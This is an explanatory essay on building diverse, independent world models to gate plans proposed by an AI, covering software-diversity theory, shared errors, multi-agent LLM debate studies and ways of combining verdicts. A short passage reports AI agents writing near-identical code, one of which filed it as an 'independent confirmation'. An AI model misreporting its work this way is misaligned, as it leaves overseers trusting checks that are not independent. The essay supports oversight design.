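The comparison changes the formalism and the level of detail together, since the agent-based model has both individual people and random events. The second row partly separates the two by keeping the equations' assumptions about who meets whom, and its results are close to those of the equations. Most of the divergence appears when the contact network is more clustered, so in this case the added detail matters more than the switch to simulating individuals.

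Rahmandad and Sterman emphasize that many of the differences are small compared with the variation due to chance. With a few highly connected people and varied contact rates, 95 per cent of runs peaked between day 4 and day 75. Without the policy, the equations' peak day fell within the agent-based model's 95 per cent range in all ten combinations, their peak size in six, and their total infected in only three. In 2 to 7 per cent of runs the outbreak died out early, which the equations can't reproduce. The equations are therefore not a sound abstraction of the agent-based model, because they allow only one course for the outbreak and the model allows many.

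Suppose a gate accepts a plan only if no more than a fifth of the population ever catches the disease. In the last column, the equations give 19.0 per cent, so the policy passes. The average is above the limit in four of the six agent-based rows, though only just for random links, at 20.1 per cent. Without the policy, the equations overestimate the total in every row. So a coarse model that overestimates infections under one plan may dangerously underestimate them under another.

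### A good fit with the wrong numbers

A coarse model can fit data closely and still contain such errors. Rahmandad and Sterman treated individual agent-based runs as the real world and fitted the equations to 200 of them for each combination. The median R² (the share of variation that the fitted curve accounts for) was at least 0.985 in every combination, but the equations matched the runs by using inaccurate parameter values. The true number of new infections per case was 4.125. When contact rates varied, the median estimate was 2.27 for the network with a few highly connected people and 1.35 for the ring.

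The same can happen with the reactor. Suppose the jacket is clean and removes 10 kilowatts per degree, but the thermometer sits in the pocket, where a quarter of the reaction takes place. Its readings match *Q*/8 perfectly, so B concludes that scale has cut the cooling to 8 kilowatts per degree. B's model works until a plan puts half the reaction in the pocket. At 340 kilowatts, the model then predicts 67.5 °C, but the pocket reaches 76 °C.

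Levins called the few coarse quantities that replace many detailed ones "sufficient parameters" and noted that they lose information. Several causes produce the same value, so nobody can infer the cause from the value alone. B's figure of 8 could come from scale or a badly placed thermometer, which require different precautions.

Rahmandad and Sterman derived both models from the same assumptions, so they measured the error that simplification introduces, not what happens when separate builders work at different levels of abstraction. They also describe a dispute over smallpox that is closer to the second case. In 2002 Kaplan, Craft and Wein used equations to argue for vaccinating a whole city after an attack. Agent-based studies by two other groups favoured vaccinating only people who had been in contact with cases, and a third group preferred a mixture. When Kaplan and his colleagues put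 the inputs from one of the agent-based studies into their own equations, they closely reproduced its results. They concluded that the disagreement came from inputs such as population size and vaccination speed, rather than from the level of detail.

This is one case, and Kaplan and his colleagues were defending their own model, but it suggests that much of the difference between separately built models can come from evidence and assumptions unrelated to their level of abstraction. Rahmandad and Sterman similarly found that adding a new influence to the model, such as people avoiding contact when they hear of cases, can matter far more than simulating individuals. If money is short, it may therefore be better to ask one builder to include more influences than to ask for more detail.

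### Watching a different quantity

Functional diversity changes more than the level of detail. For example, a shutdown system may have one channel that monitors temperature and another that monitors pressure. The channels may also act on the plant through different equipment. Bishop cites the Canadian CANDU reactors, where two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms.

The main advantage of giving channels different functions, rather than writing different code for one function, is some defence against wrong requirements. Two programs with the same function can both carry it out perfectly and both be wrong if the requirements are wrong, and Bishop warns that code diversity may only bring "high conformity to the wrong specification". He considers diverse code a reasonable choice where no other function is available and the requirements are well established, as in railway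 signalling.

Littlewood and colleagues find it plausible that functional diversity makes designers think differently, but they rely on intuition and don't measure the advantage. They treat functional diversity as a more general kind of forced diversity, so the covariance between the channels' difficulty functions still matters, even if an assessor has searched the two designs and found no shared component.

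Even without a gauge to read, a second builder can check a different property of the same plan. Builder A predicts the temperature, while Builder B could calculate how much heat the unreacted material in the vessel could still release if the cooling failed completely. Warming the contents by 1 °C takes 2,000 kilojoules, so if they are at 65 °C and the unreacted material can release at most 8,000 kilojoules, they can't get hotter than 69 °C after the feed stops. B would block any plan that lets more unreacted material than this build up.

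This check doesn't depend on any figure for the jacket's cooling, so scale can't affect it. But it averages over the whole vessel, so it would miss unreacted material that collects in the pocket. If half of the 8,000 kilojoules were released there before the heat could spread, that tenth of the contents would warm by 20 degrees. If B takes the heat of reaction from the same textbook as A, the side reaction is missing from both answers.

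## Do barriers between the builders help?

Builders who work with different formalisms, data or levels of detail can still make the same mistakes if they use the same textbook, so a manager may also want to control what each builder reads and whom they talk to. Avizienis and others who promoted N-version programming wanted the teams strictly isolated, so that one team's mistake couldn't spread to another. Littlewood and Strigini think that simply separating the teams is the most important decision a manager can make about diversity. People's mistakes are partly random, so separate teams will tend to make different ones.

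A barrier between builders doesn't change which situations are hard, so even the perfectly isolated builders in Eckhardt and Lee's proof tend to fail together. Perfect isolation is also rare in practice, so Salako and Strigini extended the theory to partly connected builders and asked whether some connections might be worth having.

### What a leak adds

Salako and Strigini use the term "common influence" for anything that affects both builders and could have turned out differently. Examples include a correction to the specification, a shared set of tests, a conversation or a change of deadline. Let *Z* be such an influence, and let θA(*x*, *z*) be the probability that builder A's version fails in situation *x* when *Z* takes the value *z*.

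Once *z* is fixed, nothing else connects the builders, so both versions fail with probability θA(*x*, *z*) × θB(*x*, *z*). The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. Averaging over the possible values of *Z* therefore gives the joint difficulty of the situation:

θAB(*x*) = θA(*x*) × θB(*x*) + *C*(*x*), where *C*(*x*) = Cov(θA(*x*, *Z*), θB(*x*, *Z*))

Averaging over situations then gives

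P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[*C*]

Without E[*C*], this is Littlewood and Miller's formula for isolated builders. Keeping the builders apart removes only E[*C*].

Suppose both builders ask the same plant engineer how much heat the jacket removes. With probability 0.9 the engineer gives the correct figure of 8 kilowatts per degree, and each model then independently misses a certain unsafe plan with probability 0.1. Otherwise the engineer gives the old figure of 10, and each model independently misses the plan with probability 0.9. A single model therefore misses the plan with probability 0.18, and both miss it with probability 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the builders had asked two equally reliable engineers who erred independently, both models would miss it with probability 0.18² = 0.032.

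If the owner learns that A's model has missed the plan, the chance that the engineer gave the wrong figure rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance that B's model has also missed the plan rises from 18 to 50 per cent.

A textbook that every builder would have used anyway isn't a common influence in this sense, because it doesn't vary between projects. Forbidding B to use it changes θB, so the ban is a form of forced diversity rather than isolation.

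### Three theorems

Salako and Strigini prove three results about the average pair of versions when one working version is enough, as under the all-must-approve rule.

Suppose both builders follow the same process, with the same steps and the same probabilities at each step. If a manager replaces a common influence with two independent ones that have the same distribution, and changes nothing else, the probability of coincident failure can't rise, because *C*(*x*) is a variance when the processes are identical, and a variance is never negative. For example, the manager could have each builder ask a different engineer instead of having both ask the same one. This result doesn't cover forbidding the builders to ask any engineer, because they might do worse with no figure than with one that is usually right.

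If the builders follow different processes, splitting the influence is still safe as long as it never affects them in opposite ways. More exactly, *C*(*x*) must not be negative in any situation, whatever values the other influences take. A deadline probably meets this condition, since extra time should help both builders with every plan. If *C*(*x*) is always negative, the manager should keep the common influence.

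The third theorem extends Littlewood and Miller's argument for mixing methods to builders who aren't isolated. If two versions built with method A would fail together as often as two built with method B, a pair with one of each will fail together no more often, even if common influences affect both. The argument for using different methods therefore doesn't depend on a perfect barrier between the builders.

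The theorems show which option is better but not by how much, and it is hard to keep everything else equal. For example, a manager could avoid a common deadline by buying B's model ready-made, but its makers may have worked quite differently. The theorems also don't settle whether builders should talk to each other. Salako and Strigini say that depends on whether the errors a conversation removes outweigh the errors it spreads.

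### A conversation that helps, and one that doesn't

Suppose two isolated builders each miss an unsafe plan with probability 0.3, so both miss it with probability 0.09. If they can talk, then four times in five they combine what they know about the jacket, and each misses the plan with probability only 0.05. The rest of the time, one persuades the other to use a bad figure, and each misses the plan with probability 0.5.

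Each model now misses the plan 14 per cent of the time, and both miss it with probability 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.052. That is well below 0.09, but more than twice the 0.02 that independent errors would give. Boeing objected that its teams would lose this benefit if they were isolated.

If a bad conversation raises each model's probability of missing the plan to 0.7 instead of 0.5, each model still looks much better than before, missing the plan 18 per cent of the time overall instead of 30. But both models now miss it at the same time in 10 per cent of cases, so the gate is slightly worse than before. Testing the models one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

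A manager can also influence all the builders in a way that makes their errors negatively related. Salako and Strigini suggest letting teams choose their own algorithms as long as they choose different ones. Suppose builders can estimate the jacket's cooling either from steady running or from how fast the vessel cools after the feed stops. If the thermometer reads low, the steady method misses a certain unsafe plan with probability 0.4 and the cool-down method misses it with probability 0.02. Each builder is equally likely to prefer either method.

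| How the builders end up with their methods | One model misses the plan | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, which both must follow | 0.21 | 0.080 |
| Each chooses separately | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| One chooses, and the other must use the other method | 0.21 | 0.008 |

The models are equally good on their own in all three rows, and the manager doesn't need to know which method is better. But the rule requires a small breach of the barrier, because someone has to tell B which method A chose. The rule also wouldn't help with the side reaction, because a builder can leave that out with either method.

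### Sharing the tests

Running the same tests on both finished models takes the least work. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calculated how sharing tests affects the chance that two versions of a program fail together. They treat the test set as a random draw from all the sets the testers might have produced, and assume that testers notice every failure and programmers fix every fault they find. Let ζ(*x*) be the probability that a version still fails in situation *x* after testing. If each version has its own test set, both fail with probability ζ(*x*)². If they share one, the probability is ζ(*x*)² plus a variance, which measures how much the chance of failure depends on which test set is drawn.

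For the reactor, suppose each builder has a 40 per cent chance of making a mistake that lets a certain unsafe plan through, and a test set has a 50 per cent chance of exposing any given mistake. If both builders make the same mistake, a test set exposes it in both models or in neither. If they make different mistakes that let the same plan through, a test set may expose only one of them.

| Testing | One model misses the plan | Both miss it, same mistake | Both miss it, different mistakes |
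|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| One set, used on both | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| A separate set for each | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Two sets, both used on both | 10% | 4% | 1% |

Shared testing improves each model, but it also makes the models more alike when their builders make the same mistake. The models then fail together on 8 per cent of occasions, twice the 4 per cent expected if their failures were independent. The pair is still better than it was without testing.

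Popov and Littlewood say that testing both versions with both test sets beats giving each version its own set, unless the extra testing finds nothing. That isn't quite right if the builders make the same mistake. The extra set then halves each model's errors, but both models still miss the plan together 4 per cent of the time, because under either arrangement they fail together only when both builders make the mistake and both sets miss it.

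The choice also depends on which part of testing is expensive. Popov and Littlewood favour a separate set of tests for each version if running tests is expensive, and pooling if writing them is. A test for a world model usually needs a real experiment, but running a model on the result takes almost no effort, so the reactor's owner should usually use every experiment on both models.

The assumption of perfect repair may not hold for world models, because a builder whose model fails a test may adjust the wrong coefficient until the model fits.

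Running the versions against each other can also expose faults. But in Popov and Littlewood's worst case, where versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer, this testing improves each version without improving the pair. Comparing only safe-or-unsafe verdicts always produces this case. Such comparisons can still remove false alarms, and comparing predicted temperatures might reveal more faults.

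### Two sessions of one AI system

Separate sessions of one language model can't read each other's drafts, but they share weights. A barrier between them prevents copying but not the errors that both would make anyway. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which AI agents improved a software library. Two agents chose the same next step before either could see the other's attempt, and they wrote nearly identical code, down to the name of a helper function. One of them later filed its result as an independent confirmation.

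The choice of language model can be a common influence on both builders. The first theorem implies that a manager who picks a model at random for each builder separately does no worse on average than one who picks a single model at random for both. This fits the gain from mixing language models in the contest programs.

Communication can increase the overlap further. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compared several ways of connecting agents. In debates, and in chains where one agent passes its work to the next, the agents' successes and failures were often more correlated than when agents ran separately. The correlations were much stronger on questions about trivia and common misconceptions than on school mathematics.

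### Agents that read each other's answers

Copying can harm a group even if it doesn't make any member less accurate. *PACE* (2026) proves this for agents who first answer independently and then, in each round, sometimes copy the answer of another agent picked at random. Each agent's average accuracy stays the same, but the answers become more correlated until everyone agrees. At first, three agents that are each right 90 per cent of the time are all wrong on one question in a thousand. After enough copying, they are all wrong on one in ten.

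Real agents also read each other's arguments, which might help them correct mistakes. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three language models, running three copies of one model at a time. In one condition, the copies debated for three rounds. In the other, they reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing each other's.

Debate raised the accuracy of the majority answer over the first vote by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. But after debating, all three copies of a model agreed on a wrong answer more often than copies that had reconsidered alone, by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 points for the three models. Shared wrong answers matter more than the majority's accuracy for a gate that requires every model to approve, so these debates would probably have made such a gate less safe.

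Batra and colleagues also ran some debates for twelve rounds. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, three debating copies were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that worked alone. Under the formula for the effective number, these figures correspond to error correlations above 0.9 with debate and between about 0.2 and 0.4 without it. Many debaters also seemed to have settled on an answer before writing any reasoning. For one model, 65 per cent of the changed answers could already be identified at that point, compared with 22 per cent for copies working alone.

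These were small models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to sway. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found similar behaviour in other models of about that size. In the worst case, the group's final answer was 32 percentage points less accurate than if the group had always kept a right answer found by any member. In a gate, the same behaviour would lose the warning from the one model that had spotted the danger.

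Teams of different models may gain more from debate than teams of identical models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), mixed teams of small language models overturned 64 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 per cent for teams of identical models. But debate did no better than a vote among nine separate answers, which used the same amount of computing, and it did worse on one set of questions.

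In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) found that communication could harm mixed teams. They gave Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini eleven optimisation problems with automatic scoring. In three setups where agents read each other's complete solutions, teams of identical models did slightly better than they would have separately, but mixed teams did slightly worse, losing 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance between the agents' solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after they interacted. One problem accounted for most of the measured benefit of mixing models. The study measured how good the solutions were, not how often the agents shared a mistake, so its results bear only indirectly on a gate.

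### How much of a message to send

How much agents tell each other also matters. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' separate answers, then showed each agent either nothing, another agent's answer, or both the answer and the full reasoning. On medical questions, they looked at pairs in which one agent's first answer was right and the other's was wrong.

The middle columns below give their results for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, assuming the two agents revise their answers independently.

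| What each agent sees | Wrong agent corrects its answer | Right agent keeps its answer | Both end up wrong | Both end up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it reconsiders | 7% | 98% | 2% | 7% |
| The other's answer | 39% | 80% | 12% | 31% |
| The other's answer and reasoning | 80% | 42% | 11% | 34% |

Suppose two agents judge whether a plan is safe, and both must approve it. If the plan is unsafe and one agent says so, the all-must-approve rule blocks it. But if the agents then exchange answers or reasoning, both approve the plan in about one in nine such cases. If the plan is safe and one agent wrongly objects, the exchange clears the false alarm about a third of the time. An exchange therefore reduces false alarms but lets more unsafe plans through. When both agents started out wrong, they rarely recovered, so an exchange would seldom reveal a side reaction that both had overlooked.

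### What to withhold

The builders for a gate should therefore not see each other's drafts or reasoning until both have finished a model, and the gate should keep the models as they were before any discussion. The agents in these experiments were not building world models, so the size of the effect may differ, but drafts contain the choices that the owner wants the builders to make separately.

Withholding data from the builders can backfire. Suppose builder A knows which supplier will deliver the next batch, and builder B knows which supplier's material contains the impurity. Neither can see the danger alone, and exchanging verdicts doesn't help, because both say "probably safe". *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If agents have separate sensor readings of the same thing, with independent errors, they can combine their evidence fully by reporting only their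 probabilities. If each knows half of a fact, such as the shape of one of two connectors that must fit together, they have to share the facts themselves. The manager should therefore pass on measurements, such as the supplier's analysis, without either builder's conclusions. An unchecked figure is riskier to pass on, because any error in it will end up in both models.

Test results are usually worth sharing, particularly when they point to a specific fault. Ann and colleagues tested teams on a problem about packing items into a limited capacity, where an agent could easily find and remove an overweight item. Mixed teams that debated produced a valid solution in all ten runs, compared with two for teams of identical models. When the broken rule was hard to locate, mixed teams failed in all ten runs and teams of identical models failed in four. The researchers suggest sharing scores or causes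 of failure instead of complete solutions, but they haven't tested which works best.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) also found that agents gained from sharing intermediate results when they could verify them. On a set of tasks where the feedback might not reliably rank partial solutions, two communicating agents did no better than the better of two separate ones. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) reports that communicating agents often left out findings that would have ruled out a wrong hypothesis, so the manager should ask specifically for negative results.

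The builders' reading of the brief is the hardest thing to handle. Popov and Littlewood point out that a clarification sent to every team works like a shared test. If it is right, it removes a fault from all the versions, but if it is wrong, it puts the same fault in all of them. Suppose the brief says that "the contents" must stay below 70 °C. A asks whether this means the average, the manager says yes, and B gets the same answer. Both models then approve the plan that holds the average at 66 °C while the pocket beside the feed pipe reaches 75 °C. If the manager had said nothing, B might have applied the limit to the hottest point and blocked the plan. When the manager is unsure, letting the builders read the brief differently is safer, because under the all-must-approve rule a reading that is too strict only causes false alarms.

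## Comparing and combining models built in different formalisms

The more the builders differ, the harder it is to compare their finished models. A few lines of code can compare programs written to the same specification because they produce the same kind of output, but world models in different formalisms may produce answers in different forms.

Suppose the reactor's owner has three models and wants to check a plan that releases 380 kilowatts. A's differential equation uses the manufacturer's figure of 10 kilowatts per degree for the jacket. B's hybrid automaton checks every figure from 8.5 to 10. C's probabilistic program draws the figure from a normal distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 0.5.

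| Model | Prediction for the plan |
|---|---|
| A | 63 °C |
| B | between 63 and 69.7 °C |
| C | about 67 °C, with a 13 per cent chance of reaching 70 °C |

A and B approve the plan without having to ask how much risk the owner accepts, but C's decision depends on the answer.

### Four steps to a comparison

The owner needs some quantities that every model can produce. An instrument at the plant should also be able to measure them, so that the owner can later compare the models with the plant. The highest temperature and the heat carried off by the cooling water would both work. "Weak cooling" would not, because it is a mode in B's automaton and A has nothing like it.

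Next, someone writes a rule for each model that turns its internal states into these quantities. A's state is a temperature and an amount of unreacted material, so its rule returns the temperature. B's rule returns a range, and the natural test is whether A's figure lies inside it, which it does. C's rule returns a distribution. A's 63 °C falls just outside the middle 95 per cent of C's runs (63.1 to 72.4 °C), so whether A agrees with C depends on the choice of cut-off. If a model divides the vessel into cells, its rule has to return the temperature of the hottest one, because an average would hide the hot pocket beside the feed pipe.

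Then all the models have to run the same plan from the same starting state. The plan might specify a feed rate in litres per minute with a surge at ten o'clock. A takes this as a curve of heat against time, and B takes it as a series of events. Small differences in timing can look like errors. A surge to 700 kilowatts initially warms the contents by 0.15 °C per second, so if B's surge starts ten seconds after A's, the two temperatures differ by up to 1.5 °C. Both peak at 69.2 °C, so comparing the peaks avoids this problem.

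Finally, the owner sets a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. With a tolerance of 3 °C, predictions of 68 and 71 °C agree even though one model passes the plan and the other blocks it, so the owner should record verdicts as well as temperatures.

Agreement within a tolerance can also hide the right answer. In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister describe five programs that return 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.3 when any answer from 3.4 to 3.6 is acceptable. With a tolerance slightly above 0.1, all five count as the same answer, but only the 3.4 is acceptable.

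### Correct models that disagree

Correct programs can disagree near a threshold. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that when programs compare numbers of limited precision, nobody can guarantee that they will reach the same result. The programs' outputs can be completely different, and a voting system may fail to reach a consensus even though none of its programs has failed.

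Suppose A's solver calculates a peak of 69.98 °C and B's calculates 70.01 °C. Both may be accurate to within 0.05 °C, which is more accuracy than the plant needs, but A passes the plan and B blocks it. If the models also simulate an emergency shutdown at 70 °C, their later predictions diverge, because the batch finishes in A's run and the operators dump it in B's. Rounding to one decimal place only moves the threshold to 69.95 °C, since 69.94 becomes 69.9 and 69.96 becomes 70.0.

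Reactor models differ by whole degrees, so this affects many more plans than rounding errors do. Suppose the two models' errors are random and independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If a plan really reaches 69 °C, each model blocks it 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of the two blocks it 29 per cent of the time. At 67 °C, at least one blocks it only 0.3 per cent of the time. An AI trying to increase output will tend to propose plans close to the limit, where these false alarms are most common.

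The owner can at least separate harmless disagreements from serious ones by allowing three verdicts. Suppose a correct model's prediction should be within 1 °C of the truth, so two correct models differ by at most 2 °C. Let "safe" mean a prediction below 68 °C, "unsafe" mean 70 °C or more, and "too close to call" mean anything between. Two correct models can still give different verdicts if one of the verdicts is "too close to call". But if one verdict is "safe" and the other is "unsafe", the predictions differ by more than 2 °C, so at least one model is wrong.

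### One translator, one specification, one list

Comparing two models can introduce an error that they share. Suppose both builders correctly use 8 kilowatts per degree for the jacket, and one program translates each plan into inputs for both models. The program gets the feed concentration wrong and gives both models a heat release of 351 kilowatts for a plan that releases 390. Both models predict 69 °C, so the plan passes, but the contents reach 74 °C.

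If each model misses 5 per cent of unsafe plans and their errors are independent, 0.25 per cent get past both. A shared translator that makes 1 per cent of unsafe plans look safe raises this to about 1.25 per cent, five times as much, however different the models are. To avoid this shared error, two people could write separate translators. A check that takes less work is to have each model output the amount of material it calculates the plan uses, and compare that with the original plan.

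The models also share a safety specification, and if it limits only the average temperature, a plan could again overheat the pocket. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to use several specifications, and they suggest doing so because it is hard to write an adequate one. Each builder could write a separate specification, but then a disagreement might come from the specifications instead of the models. Checking both models against both specifications shows which.

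Someone also has to list the disturbances that a plan must withstand, such as a pump failure. Suppose any one builder has a 30 per cent chance of forgetting that the crew sometimes shuts off the water to clean the jacket. If both models use one builder's list, there is a 30 per cent chance that neither is tested with a shutoff. If the builders write separate lists and the owner runs every item on both models, the chance falls to 9 per cent, provided that the builders forget independently. A's equations don't include a cleaning crew, but setting the jacket's cooling to zero has the same effect. Under a 400-kilowatt plan, the contents then warm by 0.2 °C per second, going from 65 to 70 °C in 25 seconds.

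### What each decision rule costs

The owner also needs a rule for combining the models' verdicts. The table compares requiring all three models to approve a plan with taking a majority vote. Each model passes 5 per cent of unsafe plans and blocks 5 per cent of safe ones. In the last two columns, all three models are wrong about the same 2 per cent of safe plans and the same 2 per cent of unsafe plans, and their other errors are independent.

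| Rule | Unsafe plans passed, independent errors | Safe plans blocked, independent errors | Unsafe plans passed, some shared errors | Safe plans blocked, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All three must approve | 0.01% | 14.3% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

If errors are independent, the all-must-approve rule blocks 1 − 0.95³ of safe plans, about one in seven. Shared errors remove most of the rule's safety advantage, as in the budget example, but it still blocks almost five times as many safe plans as the vote.

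The theory of software diversity mostly covers the all-must-approve rule, and only for dangerous errors. Littlewood and colleagues point out that more complex arrangements aren't guaranteed to beat a single program, although all the evidence they know of points to some improvement. For false alarms, the all-must-approve rule works in the opposite direction:

P(either blocks a safe plan) = P(A blocks it) + P(B blocks it) − P(both block it)

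If either model can block a plan and each blocks 5 per cent of safe plans, the pair blocks 5 per cent when they block the same plans and 10 per cent when they block entirely different ones. Making the models' errors less alike therefore increases false alarms, but it also reduces the number of unsafe plans that both models approve.

A weighted average combines the predicted temperatures before anyone compares them with the limit. Suppose three models have equal weights and independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 3 °C.

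| Rule | Passes a plan that reaches 72 °C | Blocks a plan that reaches 68 °C |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 25% | 25% |
| All three must approve | 1.6% | 58% |
| Majority of three | 16% | 16% |
| Average below 70 °C | 12% | 12% |
| Average below 68.3 °C | 1.6% | 43% |

For errors like these, averaging beats voting. Averaging with a stricter limit also beats the all-must-approve rule, since it passes as few unsafe plans and blocks fewer safe ones. But averaging works badly when one model correctly includes something that the others omit. Suppose two models leave out the side reaction and predict 62 and 63 °C, while the third includes it and correctly predicts 78 °C. The average is 67.7 °C, so the plan passes under either limit. It would also pass a majority vote, and only the all-must-approve rule blocks it. The owner should average if the models' errors are mostly random scatter, and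 use the all-must-approve rule if the greater worry is that most builders have overlooked a danger.

### Weighting models by their record

Kim, Vouk and McAllister tested a rule, which they credit to Leung, that gives more weight to programs with better records. When the only possible verdicts are safe and unsafe, a verdict of safe from a model that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds that the plan is safe by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a verdict of unsafe divides them by the same factor. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time has a factor of 99, while two models that are right 80 per cent of the time have a combined factor of 4 × 4 = 16, so the first model can outweigh the other two.

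Kim, Vouk and McAllister tried the rule on the 20 NASA programs as they were before acceptance testing. It did better than majority voting and every other method they compared, even though the programs' failures were highly correlated. But the best two programs failed on less than 1 per cent of tests and the worst six on more than half, so knowing which ones to ignore was very valuable. Five of those six failed on almost exactly the same share of tests, probably because they shared a fault. Kim, Vouk and McAllister also counted every failure as unsafe, so their results can't show how the rule affects false alarms.

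The same arithmetic supports requiring unanimity. Suppose the owner wants odds of at least 1,000 to 1 that a plan is safe, the odds are even before anyone consults the models, and each model is right 95 per cent of the time. If the models' errors are independent, three approvals give odds of 19³, or 6,859 to 1, which is enough, while two approvals and an objection give only 19 to 1. But with the shared errors in the first table of rules, all three models approve 89.3 per cent of safe plans and 2.0 per cent of unsafe ones, so three approvals give odds of only about 45 to 1. The owner then couldn't approve any plan without other grounds for thinking it safe.

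### How much error can agreement hide?

When two models give opposite verdicts on a plan, one of them must be wrong, as long as the translation is right and both use the same specification. When they agree, both may be right or both wrong. Let *e*A and *e*B be the models' error rates, *d* the share of plans on which their verdicts differ, and *c* the share on which both are wrong. Every error is either shared, and so counted in both *e*A and *e*B, or it causes a disagreement. This gives

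*e*A + *e*B = *d* + 2*c*, so *c* = (*e*A + *e*B − *d*)/2

Suppose the models disagree on 6 per cent of plans. If each is wrong on 3 per cent of plans, they share no errors. If each is wrong on 5 per cent, both are wrong on 2 per cent, and if each is wrong on 30 per cent, both are wrong on 27 per cent. The owner can measure *d* on as many invented plans as needed, but *d* is the same in all three cases, so the error rates have to come from experiments.

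The best experiments for measuring shared errors are ones that no builder saw while making a model. Subtracting the measured temperature from each model's predictions gives that model's errors, and the covariance between the two sets of errors shows how much the models err together. The owner should also check the average error, because neither the covariance nor the effective number of models detects a constant offset.

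But the thermometer's noise appears in both sets of errors and makes the models look more alike than they are. Suppose each set has a variance of 9, their covariance is 5.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C, so its variance is 4. The raw correlation is 5.5/9, or 0.61. Subtracting the noise variance from the covariance and from each variance gives (5.5 − 4)/(9 − 4), or 0.3. A thermometer that always reads low would also make two perfect models appear to share an error.

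Experiments at the plant will mostly cover safe plans. Small laboratory vessels that the staff can safely overheat would help cover unsafe ones, as would records of near misses. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no practical way to judge how correlated two versions' failures are without extensively testing the whole system.

A rough upper bound on how often two models both miss an unsafe plan doesn't need a joint test. Suppose builders make various mistakes independently, each affecting its own set of unsafe plans. If a builder makes mistake *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and it affects a share *q*ᵢ of unsafe plans, one model misses an average share of Σ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, while two models from the same process both miss an average share of Σ*p*ᵢ²*q*ᵢ. The second sum is at most the first multiplied by the largest *p*ᵢ.

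So if one model misses 5 per cent of unsafe plans and no more than one builder in ten makes any given mistake, the pair misses at most 0.5 per cent. If nine builders in ten leave out the side reaction, the bound is 4.5 per cent, hardly better than one model. An owner with cheap AI builders could ask a hundred of them to build models and count how many leave out each factor that at least one includes. This would reveal the side reaction if even one builder had included it, but not if none had.

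### Relating the models themselves

Comparing outputs shows that two models differ, but not why. Mathematicians have a stricter way to relate two models, which is to translate states of one into states of the other. Let *f* turn each state *s* of a detailed model D into a state of a simple model S. The models match exactly if running D for one second and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then running S for one second:

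*f*(D(*s*)) = S(*f*(*s*))

Suppose D is the model with the pocket at 75 °C and S has a single temperature, so *f* takes the average, 66 °C. Under a 400-kilowatt plan with a clean jacket, D has settled, so its average stays at 66 °C. In S, however, the jacket removes 10 × 41 = 410 kilowatts, so the temperature falls by 0.005 °C in one second and eventually reaches 65 °C. The two models differ because S assumes that the jacket cools liquid at the average temperature, but the jacket touches only the liquid outside the pocket.

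An exact match would be a problem for a gate, because S would be a simplified copy of D, much as in a sound abstraction, and couldn't catch D's mistakes. For models from separate builders, the useful result is a list of places where the match fails.

### What ARIA and the Topos Institute have built

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop a general version of this mathematics, but had not done so as of May 2026. Ammann describes it as a "common substrate" in which modellers can express, combine and refine different modelling languages. She expects it to come from category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, because Petri nets, hybrid automata and electronic circuits can all be treated as diagrams of objects related by rules. The substrate is also meant to handle both ordinary probability and uncertainty that can't be quantified.

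Ammann's programme lists 22 theory projects, seven of them closed, meant to produce a single definition of the languages. David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK leads one of the active projects and is developing a theory of systems with Matteo Capucci. According to notes on LocalCharts, a research website, the theory covers both composing and comparing models, and hybrid systems are among the open problems. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, an undated blog post, reports that the programme has cut all but a few teams from its main project and now concentrates on core software, Myers's theory and some example applications.

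*ACT for modeling* describes how developers are putting ideas from that theory into CatColab, a web tool for building formal models collaboratively. Topos Institute announced the tool's first release in *Introducing CatColab* (2024). CatColab supports several kinds of diagram, including Petri nets, which show tokens moving between places, and stock-flow diagrams, which show quantities that fill and drain. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) provides a common mathematical basis for stock-flow diagrams and two related types.

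The June 2026 release, described in Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), goes furthest. Modellers can now join models in any of the tool's languages by sharing variables, and can write systems of differential equations directly if the terms are polynomials. The reactor's temperature equation meets this condition. The reaction rate usually rises with temperature through an exponential term, but modellers can often rewrite such terms as polynomials by adding variables, much as the release post defines sine and cosine by a pair of equations. The tool can derive the equations for a joined model and simulate it.

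These features join parts of one model, and the release post doesn't mention any way to compare two models of the same vessel. Support for agent-based models is only planned. In July, Cuffaro was still working on how to connect Decapodes, a program for equations that vary over space (*More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, 2026). One difficulty, according to *Set-theoretic models of double theories* (Patterson, 2026), is that CatColab's original design treats a model as a category, which doesn't suit many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations.

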